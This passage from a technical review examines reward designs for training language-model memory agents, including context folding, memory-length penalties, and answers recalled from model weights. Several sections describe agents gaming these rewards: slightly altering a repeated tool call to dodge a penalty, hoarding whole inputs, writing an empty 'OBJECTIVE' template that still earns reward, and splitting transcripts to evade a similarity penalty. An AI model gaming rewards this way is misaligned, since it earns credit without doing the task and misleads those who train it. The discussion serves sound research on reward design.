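Shao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without the consistency loss. Without it, the model began producing a lot of repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. With it, responses stayed at about 1,200 to 1,400 tokens. In an example from the paper about a film with a Guns N' Roses song, the summary from the run with the loss contained the facts, while the summary from the run without it also recounted the agent's searches.

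Stability clearly improved, at least in this one comparison, but the accuracy results were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 26.7% to 29.5%. On PopQA, a set of simpler factual questions, it fell from 29.2% to 29.0%. Shao and colleagues don't test the summary rewards separately, so there is no evidence that the penalty for invented summaries reduces invention.

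The consistency loss also slows training and uses much more memory. Even when Shao and colleagues trained on only half of the turns, it increased the time per training step from about 98 to 934 seconds and peak memory from 85 to 406 gigabytes. The full history has to pass through the model in one piece, which would be hardest on very long tasks, where folding is most useful.

### Penalties for an overfull context and repeated calls

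The systems above discard folded text, so an agent that needs a lost detail has to redo the work. *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Mem-α's) keeps the original text in an outside store. When the agent compresses its context, it files passages under labels and keeps a short summary that lists the labels and what each one contains. It can later retrieve a passage by its label. In one example, from a repair to the mathematics library SymPy, the agent compressed about 5,400 tokens of reasoning and tool output into a summary of 300. To store a passage word for word, the agent quotes only a few words from its beginning, middle and end, and the system copies the rest.

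The agent decides when to compress. At every step it receives a message with the current size of its working context and the threshold, 8,000 tokens in training. The reward is

reward = task success − overflow penalty − repetition penalty − format penalty

overflow penalty = sum over steps of max(0, context size − threshold) / (threshold × number of steps), at most 1

repetition penalty = repeated tool calls / all tool calls except those for compression and retrieval

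format penalty = malformed tool calls / attempted tool calls

In a 40-step episode with ten steps at 12,000 tokens and the rest below the threshold, the overflow penalty is 10 × 4,000 / (8,000 × 40), or 0.125. A call counts as repeated if it has the same tool and arguments as an earlier one and nothing has changed in between. The agent is supposed to look up the earlier result in its store instead, but it could evade the penalty for repeated calls by changing an argument slightly, for example by asking for lines 100 to 161 of a file after viewing lines 100 to 160.

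FoldGRPO penalizes particular tokens, whereas MemexRL lowers the reward for the whole attempt, including all the stretches between compressions. MemexRL's penalties therefore count in failed attempts too, and they rank attempts that have the same outcome. If all eight attempts succeed, the one that stayed within its limit and repeated nothing has the highest advantage. The same applies if all eight fail, so training then encourages the failed attempt with the smallest penalty. In most groups with both successes and failures, the successful attempts should still rank higher, because the penalties averaged only about 0.4 in total at the start of training and 0.1 at the end.

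The overflow penalty applies to the working context but not the external store, so the agent can still save everything it sees. Wang and colleagues write that the reward also accounts for oversized stored passages, but their formula has no term for them.

They tested the method in a modified version of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent may look around the room only once, and the system cuts its summaries off at 300 tokens. If the agent forgets the numbers that identify the objects and places it saw, it has to retrieve them from the store. These changes make it hard to succeed without using the memory. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 24.2% of the tasks before training and 85.6% after it, while its peak working context fell from 16,934 to 9,634 tokens. The trained model compressed its context about three times per episode instead of six or seven, and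 retrieved stored text six or seven times instead of once.

The agent learned to use its store, but we can't tell whether the penalties were responsible, because Wang and colleagues compare the model before and after training rather than models trained with and without penalties. An agent that finishes sooner also accumulates less text, which could explain part of the drop in context size. But when Sun and colleagues trained their agent on outcome reward alone, it let its main thread grow, so the overflow penalty probably contributed.

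### Task reward and ordinary files

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. Their system, CAMG-RL, gives a four-billion-parameter model a command line and a folder that lasts for the whole episode. The model has no special memory tools, but it can write notes in the folder as ordinary files. It trains on four kinds of task at once: a series of six related purchases, software repairs, research questions, and the development of small machine-learning models.

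When the working context is nearly full, or one purchase is complete, the environment prompts the agent to write a continuation file of up to 8,192 bytes. Once the file exists, the environment clears the history and leaves only the instructions and the file's location. The agent has to open the file to find out what it was doing. The agent may also keep other notes.

Luo and colleagues use PPO, a reinforcement learning method that replaces the group average with a prediction from a second network:

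advantage of a response = reward from that response to the end of the episode − predicted reward at that point

A note written early can therefore receive credit for a much later success. The table below gives the average success rate over the four kinds of task, each with 128 test tasks.

| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.4% |
| CAMG-RL | 54.4% |
| Trained and tested with only the continuation file | 41.8% |
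| No updates from responses that access memory files | 21.1% |
| CompactionRL, which keeps summaries in the context | 48.0% |
| AgeMem, with six special memory tools, trained on the task reward | 25.3% |
| AgeMem, trained with its original recipe | 38.7% |

CAMG-RL's lead over CompactionRL persisted when Luo and colleagues trained each system five times. CAMG-RL averaged 55.3% and CompactionRL 47.1%, with standard deviations of about three points. The lead seems to depend on the additional notes, because the version of CAMG-RL with only a continuation file did worse than CompactionRL.

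In the 21.1% variant, the agent still wrote and read files and was rewarded in the same way, but training skipped every response that read or wrote a memory file. The result is close to the untrained model's, so the agent did not learn to manage memory as a by-product of learning the tasks. The environment's rules probably also contributed to the drop. In the shopping task, the next request arrives only after the agent has written a valid continuation file, so an agent that never learns to write one gets stuck after its first purchase.

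A separate test shows that the trained agent uses what it writes. Luo and colleagues emptied the memory files just after an episode's history was first cleared, leaving everything else the same. Average success fell by 14.1 points. Replacing the files' contents with notes of the same length from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points.

### Are folding penalties unnecessary?

Luo and colleagues emphasize that CAMG-RL learns from task reward, without credit designed specifically for memory. The experiment doesn't show that the penalties in FoldGRPO and MemexRL are unnecessary, mainly because CAMG-RL's agent does not have to decide when to fold. When space runs short, the environment requests a fold and repeats the request until the agent complies. This rule replaces the penalty Sun and colleagues apply to an overfull main thread, since the thread cannot overfill in the same way.

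The reward also includes small memory penalties. A failed attempt to write the continuation file lowers the reward by 0.1 in the coding tasks and 0.02 in the research tasks, where twelve invalid actions of any kind end the episode. These penalties don't depend on the file's contents, but they train the agent to carry out the fold.

AgeMem's results are another reason for caution. Its agent has to call a compression tool itself, and when trained with task reward alone, it hardly learned to use its tools. In 33 of the 128 research tasks, it failed to compress in time and the episode ended early, which brought its success rate below the untrained model's. With AgeMem's original recipe, which includes rewards for using memory, success on these tasks rose from 28.1% to 47.7%. The recipe also changes the training order and the algorithm, so the rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

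Luo and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to models' familiarity with file commands. Models see many of these commands before reinforcement learning begins, so the agent writes usable notes from the start and training can reinforce the ones that help. AgeMem's agent tried to use its special tools in only 53 of about 262,000 responses, which left almost nothing to reinforce. A penalty or bonus is most useful when the desired behaviour is rare, and CAMG-RL suggests that a familiar tool can sometimes make up for the lack of one.

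Task reward alone can also reward useless notes. In one episode reprinted by Luo and colleagues, the agent had to classify students' learning styles from descriptions in Indonesian. When the environment asked for a continuation file, the agent wrote a template but left it unfilled, so the entry for the objective was just the word "OBJECTIVE". The environment accepted the file because it was not blank. Once the history was gone, the agent found nothing useful in the file, so it looked through the folder, found a bug in its unfinished program and fixed it. The episode earned 1.14, more than an ordinary success. Unless the second network had already predicted such a high reward, the update encouraged the agent to write empty templates.

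A direct test would be to retrain CAMG-RL with a penalty for poor notes, or to let the agent choose when to fold and compare training with and without an overflow penalty. Luo and colleagues ran neither comparison. They also did not penalize the size of the additional notes, so the agent could still hoard them. Files that last for a whole episode could also carry a leaked answer as easily as a legitimate note.

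### Compaction in commercial coding models

Developers of commercial models call folding the entire context "compaction". OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) introduced the company's first coding model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, over millions of tokens in a single task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists software tasks the model trained on, including reviewing code and preparing proposed changes. These descriptions don't specify whether a summary earned any reward of its own.

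Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cursor, March 2026) explains that the software company Cursor includes the Composer coding model's summaries of its own context in reinforcement learning. An episode can therefore run far beyond the context window and still provide a training signal. i-SCOOP's *Cursor Composer 2 puts the focus on long horizon coding*, a secondhand account, reports that the final reward covers the entire chain of work and summaries. A summary earns credit when it helps the model finish the task and loses credit when it causes a failure.

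This is an outcome reward, so, as in MemAgent, a poor summary in a successful episode still earns credit. A summary published by the news aggregator daily.dev, *Training Composer for longer horizons*, reports that, compared with an elaborate prompt for writing summaries, Composer's method halved the errors due to compaction and used a fifth of the tokens. An early version of Composer 2 worked for 170 turns on compiling the video game Doom for a different type of processor, and several times reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The comparison with the prompt is Cursor's own. It suggests that training improves summaries, but it doesn't show whether a different reward would have worked better.

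## Storing everything, and putting a price on memory

An agent that never condenses its working context eventually runs out of room, but one that writes to a memory bank usually doesn't. Unless the reward penalizes length, an agent with a memory bank can therefore store nearly all its input without losing reward.

A large memory is a hoard only if a much smaller one would have supported the same answers. Keeping most of the text is justified when the questions draw on most of it. In Mem-α, Wang and colleagues built some episodes from SQuAD, with about 97 questions on 10,600 tokens of text, or one for every 110 tokens. In others, built from BookSum, the writer reads a book chapter of about 15,400 tokens and the only task afterwards is to summarize it. The trained writer kept 10,100 tokens of the SQuAD text and 2,200 of the BookSum text. The near-complete copy of the SQuAD text was justified.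 Before training, the writer had kept only 3,300 tokens of it and the reader had answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% after training.

Hoarding is harder to identify in other cases. In the TREC-C dataset, the writer reads example questions labelled by type, and the reader then has to classify new ones. The memory was 4,000 tokens long for a 3,900-token text. A version of Mem-α trained with a higher penalty for length kept only 400 tokens, a tenth as many, and scored 56% instead of 67%. Whether the longer memory counts as hoarding depends on how much those 11 points of accuracy are worth, and whoever designs the reward has to set that value.

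### Why copying pays

A writer that condenses text before the question is available may discard the answer. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, measured this risk without training any model. They cut recordings of web-browsing agents into single page visits, with a median length of 7,261 tokens, and stored each visit as raw text, as a summary, and as a structured record with fields such as action, outcome and lesson. A frozen reader then answered each question twice, first with four unrelated page visits in its context and then with the stored visit added. The gain is the second score minus the first. Each answer scores 0 or 1, so an average gain of 0.3 means 30 more correct answers per hundred.

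Where the visit contained the answer, raw text gained 0.35, summaries 0.04 and structured records 0.01. Yang and colleagues had padded the shorter versions with unrelated text, so the total context was equally long in all three cases. They also cut the raw text down to its last few thousand or few hundred tokens, without regard to content:

| Text kept | Gain | Cases where the text still contained the answer |
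|---|---|---|
| Whole page visit | +0.34 | 100% |
| Last 4,096 tokens | +0.31 | 84% |
| Last 1,024 tokens | +0.19 | 48% |
| As many tokens as the summary (about 320) | +0.08 | 29% |

Shortened versions that still contained the answer gained 0.32 on average, almost as much as the full text, while those that had lost it gained about zero. The summaries did not do measurably better than the blind cut of the same length.

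A writer that starts training at this level would lose about 30 points of accuracy by summarizing instead of copying. An outcome reward alone would therefore push it towards copying, as in the made-up example of four attempts.

The gap may be smaller elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested only factual recall, and on two coding benchmarks even the raw memories had no measurable effect. All the summaries came from one model with one prompt, and a model told to keep names and numbers might preserve more answers. Cutting the text changes its length as well as its content, so the table is consistent with missing answers causing the loss but doesn't prove it. The unrelated visits also never contained competing evidence, which probably makes raw text look better than it would in a real system. The reader still failed in 54% of the cases where it had the full visit, including the answer.

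### Hard caps

The simplest remedy is a fixed limit, such as the 1,024 tokens of MemAgent's note. But one limit has to suit every text, and 1,024 tokens could not hold the information needed to answer the questions in the SQuAD episodes. When Wang and colleagues ran MemAgent on their own datasets, it kept about 840 tokens and scored 0.236 on average, compared with 0.642 for Mem-α, which kept 7,900. The comparison puts MemAgent at a disadvantage, because it normally sees the question while reading and here received only a description of the task.

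A cap on one part of the memory is easy to get around. Mem-α limits a core summary to 512 tokens but puts no limit on its lists of facts and events, so the agent can use the lists to store whatever doesn't fit in the summary. A cap also gives the agent no reason to write less than it allows.

### Mem-α's charge for length

Wang and colleagues instead make the reward depend on how much of the input the memory takes up:

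compression reward = 1 − memory length / input length

They add this to the other terms with a weight of 0.05:

reward at step *t* = correctness + format score + 0.05 × compression reward + γ × content score

The format score is the share of the writer's commands that run without error, and the content score is the share that a judge considers appropriate for the type of memory. The paper gives γ as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another, and 0.1 fits the published results.

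Suppose the input is 30,000 tokens long. A full copy has a compression reward of 0, and a 3,000-token store has one of 0.9. At a weight of 0.05, the shorter store gains 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 in total reward. Since correctness runs from 0 to 1, copying still earns a higher total reward if it raises accuracy by more than 4.5 percentage points. If the 31-point gap between raw text and summaries in Yang and colleagues' experiment applied here, the weight would have to exceed 0.34 for the shorter store to earn more.

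Raising the compression weight is also risky, because an empty store earns the highest compression reward. The table below shows correctness plus the weighted compression reward for four invented stores. Both sets of notes are 3,000 tokens long. With an empty store, the reader gets 20% of the answers right from general knowledge or by guessing.

| Weight | Full copy (70% correct) | Good notes (60%) | Poor notes (25%) | Empty store (20%) |
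|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.295 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 5.10 | 4.75 | 5.20 |

If a writer takes good notes, any weight between about 0.11 and 4 makes keeping those notes the best choice, and above 4 storing nothing is best. If it takes poor notes, no weight makes keeping them the best choice, because copying everything is best below 0.5 and storing nothing is best above it. Writers tend to select poorly when training begins, so a weight that would suit a trained writer can teach a beginner to store nothing. Raising the weight gradually might avoid this, but Wang and colleagues keep it fixed.

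They trained versions with four different weights. NLU, in the last two columns, is another set of labelled examples, with 68 categories.

| Weight | Average score | Average memory, in tokens | BookSum memory | NLU memory | NLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 7,900 | 4,500 | 5,400 | 0.629 |
| 0.05 | 0.642 | 7,900 | 2,200 | 6,500 | 0.658 |
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 4,700 | 3,000 | 800 | 0.176 |
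| 0.4 | 0.509 | 3,600 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 0.405 |

At the chosen weight of 0.05, the memory penalty did not change the average memory size, which stayed at 73% of the average text length. The only large change was on BookSum, where the memory shrank by half and the score stayed about the same (0.183 without the penalty and 0.187 with it), so at least half of the BookSum memory had been unnecessary. A small penalty should work best when, as here, storing more text hardly affects the score. On SQuAD, by contrast, nearly every passage contains the answer to some question, and even a weight of 0.2 left 9,800 tokens in memory.

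At 0.2, the memories for all three sets of labelled examples collapsed to fewer than 1,000 tokens. By the figures above, the short memory earns about 0.74 on TREC-C from correctness and compression together, while the long one would have earned 0.66. On PubMed, the two earn about the same. But on NLU, the short memory earns only 0.35 and the long one would have earned 0.65, so the writer lost reward as well as accuracy. A likely explanation is that one model trains on all three sets, which look alike, so a habit that raises reward on one spreads to the others.

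### SumOne's charge

Some rewards need a length penalty. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a two-billion-parameter model to summarize the older history of other agents, without using questions or task results. During training, a program hides about half of the original history, in blocks of roughly 512 tokens. A frozen nine-billion-parameter model tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the text still visible. A judge then estimates recall, the share of the hidden content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports.

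reward = average over hidden blocks of (recall + precision) − λ × summary length / maximum length

Without the last term, the length penalty, the best summary would be a copy of the history, from which every block could be recovered. The reconstruction score gives the same weight to a routine tool message as to a crucial test result, so only the length penalty discourages the summarizer from keeping everything.

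Zhang and colleagues got the best results with a λ of 0.1. At that value, lengthening a summary from half the maximum length to the full maximum lowers the reward by 0.05, which a 2.5-point gain in both recall and precision would offset. When they lowered λ to 0.01, the summaries became unnecessarily long without a proportional improvement in performance. When they raised it to 0.2, the score on LongMemEval fell from 0.47 to 0.38, apparently because the summarizer dropped useful information.

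The two penalties also scale differently with input length. Mem-α divides by the length of the input, so storing a given passage incurs a tenth of the penalty when the input is ten times as long. SumOne divides by a fixed maximum, so the penalty per stored token is the same however long the history is.

On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, an agent with SumOne's summaries scored 0.48 at 22% of the cost of the same agent with its full history, which scored 0.52. The loss was larger on LongMemEval, where SumOne scored 0.47 and the full history scored 0.77. This is probably because a summarizer that can see the agent's current task can partly predict what will matter later, but questions about a long conversation can concern any detail in it.

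### CMI-Mem's penalties

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-Mem*, a different team from Mem-α's, multiply the reward by a length factor:

penalized reward = reward × (1 − weight × length score)

The length score depends on the memory's length relative to a set threshold. Because the length penalty is a fraction of the reward, a memory that earns no reward can't gain from being short. If the reward were based on correctness alone, the empty store in the example above would score higher than the full copy only if the penalty removed more than 71% of the copy's reward. A separate penalty of 0.5 for taking no action further discourages an empty store.

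Two further penalties apply to duplicates. One, with a weight of 0.3, lowers the reward when the writer adds the same content several times within a session. The other, with a weight of 0.5, applies to copies and near-copies of entries from other sessions. Wang and colleagues say these penalties are meant to keep the writer from exploiting repetitive memories. They don't report that any writer had done so, and they mostly took the settings from an earlier system, MemBuilder, so the penalties look like a precaution.

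CMI-Mem also rewards new information directly. CMI stands for conditional mutual information, which here means how much an entry conveys about the current session beyond what related memories already contain. The system represents the session and the entry as lists of numbers called embeddings, subtracts the part of each that stored memories can account for, and measures how similar the remainders are. An entry that repeats a stored fact should score close to 0.

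By this measure alone, the ideal entry would be a transcript of the session, with a similarity of 1. But Wang and colleagues convert the similarity into a reward that peaks at 0.35 and falls off on both sides:

information reward = exp(−(similarity − 0.35)² / (2 × 0.15²))

A transcript earns less than 0.0001. The peak was introduced to stabilize training, and discouraging wholesale copying seems to be a by-product. A writer could probably avoid this low reward by splitting the transcript into many short entries, each only moderately similar to the whole session. The duplicate penalties would not apply, so only the length penalty would discourage this.

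In training, 30% of the combined reward came from this term and 70% from questions. Compared with a reward based only on questions, the combination shortened the memory by about 7%, from 454,000 to 420,000 characters, and raised accuracy on LongMemEval from 56.5% to 67.0%. In their ablations, Wang and colleagues varied the information term but not the length and duplicate penalties, so they did not measure how much those penalties help.

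### How often writers have hoarded

Four of the trained writers discussed so far produced more text than their task seems to have needed: LinkedIn's with no length limit, Fine-Mem's with double weight on the chunk questions, SumOne's with a weak penalty on memory length, and Mem-α's on BookSum with no such penalty.

Only Fine-Mem and Mem-α keep a memory bank, and in both, the writer sometimes stored at least as much text as it had read. In Mem-α this happened on sets of labelled examples such as TREC-C, where the versions with shorter memories scored lower, so it wasn't clearly hoarding. In Fine-Mem the score fell as the memory grew, which looks more like hoarding, although token counts can't confirm that the writer was copying passages. There are good reasons to expect writers to hoard entire inputs, but so far the evidence that they do is partial.

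CMI-Mem guards against hoarding but reports no case of it, and MemAgent's cap prevents wholesale copying of long texts from the start. We can't tell much from this about how common hoarding would be without guards, because developers usually add them before training begins. Mem-α, however, was also run without a length penalty, and its average memory was no longer than with the penalty set to 0.05. Either the model writing the memory had little tendency to hoard, or the penalty was too small to restrain it.

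### Selecting at reading time

An obvious objection to all these penalties is that a year of conversation takes up very little disk space, and a system that keeps all of it can decide what is relevant once it has the question. CMI-Mem already does part of this. Its entries link to the original dialogue, which the reader also receives, so the length penalty limits the index and not the archive. When the same prompted model wrote the memory, Wang and colleagues' system scored 87.0% on a test of classification from examples, while MemBuilder's version, which lacks these links, scored 43.6%.

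The best case for the objection is LazyMem, by Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, who are not the team behind MemAgent. LazyMem stores every message word for word and does nothing else until a question arrives. It then works in four steps:

1. A search by keywords and by meaning retrieves up to 50 messages.
2. The system adds the two messages before and after each one and divides the result into overlapping windows of at most eight messages.
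3. A four-billion-parameter model reads the windows in parallel and marks each message as one to keep or drop. It shortens the messages it keeps to what the question requires.
4. A larger frozen model answers from the shortened messages.

The small model first learns from examples labelled by a larger one and then trains with a group-relative method. The main part of its reward uses the benchmark's own labels of which messages contain the evidence:

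action reward = η × share of evidence messages kept + (1 − η) × share of other messages dropped

The weight η is above 0.5 because the answering model can't recover a dropped piece of evidence, while an unnecessary message only adds clutter. A model that keeps everything in a mixed window earns η but not the rest. Later in training, a judge also scores whether each shortened message is faithful to the original and useful for the question. The reward has no length penalty, yet the text that reaches the answering model averages only 213 tokens. Once the question is known, the reward can penalize irrelevant material directly instead of using length as a proxy.

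On 100 test questions from LongMemEval, LazyMem answered 85% correctly. When the answering model was given the 50 retrieved messages unprocessed, it answered 75% correctly and used nearly 69 times as many tokens. The best of the systems that build their memory in advance reached 82%, only three questions fewer than LazyMem. LazyMem had also trained on other questions from the same benchmark. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations that it had not trained on, LazyMem scored 68%, hardly better than the 67% reached by giving the model 20 unprocessed messages.

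One reply to the objection is that a full archive is harder to search. In *MemCoRe*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined A-MEM, an existing system that retains nearly all the raw information. On LoCoMo, close to half of the evidence was missing from A-MEM's top 20 search results, and 28.2% of those results were near-duplicates of one another. In a separate test, answers got worse as Zhang and colleagues mixed more irrelevant entries in with the evidence. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' archive of page visits, the better of two search methods placed only 40% of the visits containing an answer in its top ten.

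A wider search can overcome much of this. With 50 messages and their neighbours, LazyMem had the complete evidence for 98% of the LongMemEval questions and 89% of the LoCoMo questions. But retrieving more text does not always improve the answers. When Yu and colleagues gave the answering model 50 unprocessed messages instead of 20, accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on questions about the timing of events, but fell from 63% to 52% on questions that combine several conversations. LazyMem's small model filters out most of the irrelevant text, but it also loses details. Of the 15 LongMemEval errors that annotators traced to a cause, 13 arose because the model had dropped or distorted evidence. Most of these involved several conversations, where a detail that looks minor in one message can matter when combined with another.

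Storing everything can also put users' privacy at risk, because raw histories may contain sensitive information. Yu and colleagues recommend that real systems obtain consent, limit how long they keep the data and let users delete it.

The work of reading stored text recurs with every question. LazyMem took an average of 41 seconds per question, which is faster than an earlier system of the same kind but slower than two systems that had prepared their memories in advance. A summary takes work to write once but little to read afterwards. When Yang and colleagues counted the tokens used for writing, summaries provided more benefit per token than raw text only if the reader used each one more than about 5.5 times. That figure is uncertain because the benefit of their summaries was not clearly above zero. Better summaries would lower that threshold, so the case for training a writer is strongest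 where the same memory will serve many questions.

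## Answers memorised in the model's weights

Prior knowledge stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can let a memory agent answer correctly from useless notes. A model trained on text about Adriana Trigiani may have memorised that she lives in Greenwich Village. It can then answer the *Big Stone Gap* question even if it overlooks both relevant articles.

An answer in the model's weights may come from general knowledge, or the model may have learned the test item itself (the question together with its gold answer). This can happen if its training data included a copy of the benchmark or if the same question came up during reinforcement learning. General knowledge helps with any question about the fact, whereas a learned test item may help only with that one question. A model that has learned the item can also reproduce quirks of the gold answer, such as a misspelling.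 Systems such as TMEM store memory in the weights by design, so for them an answer from the weights is not a shortcut.

### How known answers weaken the training signal

Suppose an agent takes useful notes in half of its attempts at a question and useless notes in the other half. With useful notes it always answers correctly. With useless notes it answers correctly only if it recalls the answer from its weights, which happens with probability *k*. The average reward is then (1 + *k*)/2, and subtracting it from each reward gives these advantages:

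| Chance of recall *k* | Average reward | Average advantage with useful notes | Average advantage with useless notes | Useless notes that earn a positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 90% |

Recall never makes useless notes score better than useful ones, but it shrinks the difference, which weakens the training signal for improving the notes. At *k* = 0.6, most attempts with useless notes succeed anyway, and the update reinforces those notes too. Only the failures, at −0.8 each, make useless notes less likely.

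In MemAgent the same model writes the notes and gives the answer, so rewarding a successful attempt reinforces the recalled answer as well as the notes. If that makes recall more reliable, *k* rises and the signal for good notes weakens further. With a length penalty, an empty memory earns the highest reward once the reader can recall the answers, because notes no longer improve correctness.

### Removing questions the model can already answer

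The usual defence is to remove such questions before training. Yu and colleagues gave HotpotQA questions, without any text to read, to two models not yet trained to manage memory, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They dropped a question if either model had a "Best-Of-2" score of 100%. This term usually means that the better of two attempts counts, so one fully correct answer would exclude the question. The filter removed about half of 80,000 questions, and the first 32,768 of the remainder became the training set for the first stage. The researchers used a similar procedure to produce the 128 test questions from a separate part of HotpotQA.

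Half is a large share of questions for two small models to answer correctly with nothing to read. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions and questions that offer two names to choose from. Removing questions answered by luck also makes sense, because a lucky guess, like a memorised answer, isn't evidence of good notes.

The filter is much better at catching answers that a model recalls reliably than answers it recalls occasionally. It keeps a question only if all four attempts fail. If each model has a chance *p* of answering correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)⁴, which is 6% for *p* = 0.5, 24% for *p* = 0.3 and 66% for *p* = 0.1. Training then makes 16 attempts at each remaining question. At *p* = 0.1, the chance that at least one of 16 closed-book attempts would be correct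 is 81%.

Yu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter agent, which probably knew some answers that the 7-billion-parameter models did not. They describe the filter only for the first stage of training. The second stage used 2,560 examples, some of them from another collection of questions about documents.

Questions that combine two facts are a further problem because the filter tests only the final answer. A model may have memorised who directed *Big Stone Gap* but not where she lives. The question still passes the filter, and the agent can answer it correctly using a note that leaves out who directed the film. That note may be useless to a reader who doesn't already know this.

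The filter matters for interpreting MemAgent's best-known result, that its accuracy hardly depends on the length of the text. The 14-billion-parameter agent answered 80% of the test questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 71% at 3.5 million. Good notes would keep accuracy nearly flat, but so would answers from the weights, which don't depend on the document. The best reason to credit the notes is that the filter had removed questions the model could already answer from its weights, which holds as long as the model doesn't get better at recalling answers during training.

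### Reinforcement learning can improve recall

A model's recall of memorised answers may well improve with training. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models on closed-book questions, which they had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

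To make sure the models weren't simply learning the test answers, Yang and colleagues removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. They searched for candidates by similarity in meaning and had a language model check each match. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly before and after training.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
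|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Recall improved on every set except SimpleQA, whose questions are so hard that the models had rarely answered them correctly. The gains also carried over when Yang and colleagues trained on one set and tested on another, again except with SimpleQA. On Natural Questions, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 25.2% to 41.9%.

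The training questions didn't contain these test facts, so training cannot have taught them to the models. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly made existing knowledge easier to reach. After training, the models often did as well with one or two attempts per question as they previously had with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the untrained models could reach most of the same answers.

A filter that allows two attempts per model can keep questions that the model later learns to answer from its weights. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training, then looked at the questions where the model's most probable answer was wrong. Where the correct answer had appeared in nine to 16 of the samples, training corrected about 52% of the errors. A question in that range has a 59% to 75% chance of passing Yu and colleagues' filter, which makes four attempts in total,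 assuming both of their models recall the answer at that rate. Even where the correct answer had never appeared, training corrected 6% to 13% of the errors.

The questions that remain after filtering may be especially good for improving recall. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on easier and harder questions. Questions whose answer had not appeared in any of the 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. The correct answer to some of these questions still appeared occasionally during training, and each time it did, the update made it more likely.

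The effect should be smaller when training a memory agent. Yang and colleagues' models had nothing to read, so they could earn a reward only through recall. A memory agent has the document, and most of its correct answers presumably come from its notes, so training probably reinforces reading rather than recall. Yang and colleagues also found only marginal gains when they rewarded exact matches instead of using a judge, and MemAgent's reward comes from a fixed rule. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect the filter to become outdated, but not an estimate of how quickly.

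It does suggest a rough limit on how much recall can contribute. Even after training aimed directly at recall, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 34% on Natural Questions, and Yang and colleagues had not removed questions whose answers the model already knew. The 7B MemAgent, built on the same model, correctly answered about 80% of a filtered test set on texts of up to 112,000 tokens. The question sets differ, but recall is unlikely to account for most of MemAgent's score.

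Developers could repeat the filter during training with the current model instead of the original one. This would take little compute, because a closed-book attempt requires only the question and a short answer, while each training attempt reads about 28,000 tokens. Allowing more attempts per question would also catch more answers that the model recalls only occasionally.

### A disputed name

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), a different team from SumOne's and MemCoRe's, criticize MemAgent more directly in *ConvMem*. They argue that reinforcement learning leads memory agents to answer from their weights instead of from the text. Their system, ConvMem, needs no training. A frozen model summarizes overlapping sections of the text in parallel, then summarizes the summaries until they are short enough to answer from. They are promoting a rival method, which is a reason to check their evidence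 carefully.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is the question "Which filmmaker was known for animation, Lev Yilmaz or Pamela B. Green?" The gold answer is "Levni Yilmaz", which they call a typo. They report that the document has "Lev Yilmaz" and that ConvMem gave this name, while the trained MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz". They take this as proof that MemAgent ignored the document and reproduced a memorised label.

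But "Levni" is not a typo. MDWiki's *Lev Yilmaz*, a later copy of the Wikipedia article about him, begins with "Levni Yilmaz" and gives his birth name as Levni R. Yilmaz. VICE also calls him Levni in its interview with him, *Levni Yilmaz Thinks Your Motives Are Childish*.

This suggests a much simpler explanation, that MemAgent may have copied its answer from the HotpotQA document. HotpotQA's documents come from Wikipedia, and each consists of an article's title followed by text from its opening. If the article already began the same way when the dataset was built, the document contained both "Lev" in the title and "Levni" in the first sentence. In that case, the person who wrote the gold answer probably copied it from there too. Zhang and colleagues do not print the passage, so we can't confirm this from their paper, but copying seems more likely than a memorised typo.

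Even if the document contained only "Lev", the example would not prove that MemAgent had memorised a label, because the model could have learned the filmmaker's full name in pretraining. It also would not show that reinforcement learning was responsible, since Zhang and colleagues do not report what the same agent answered before that training. A single example does not show how often an agent answers from its weights.

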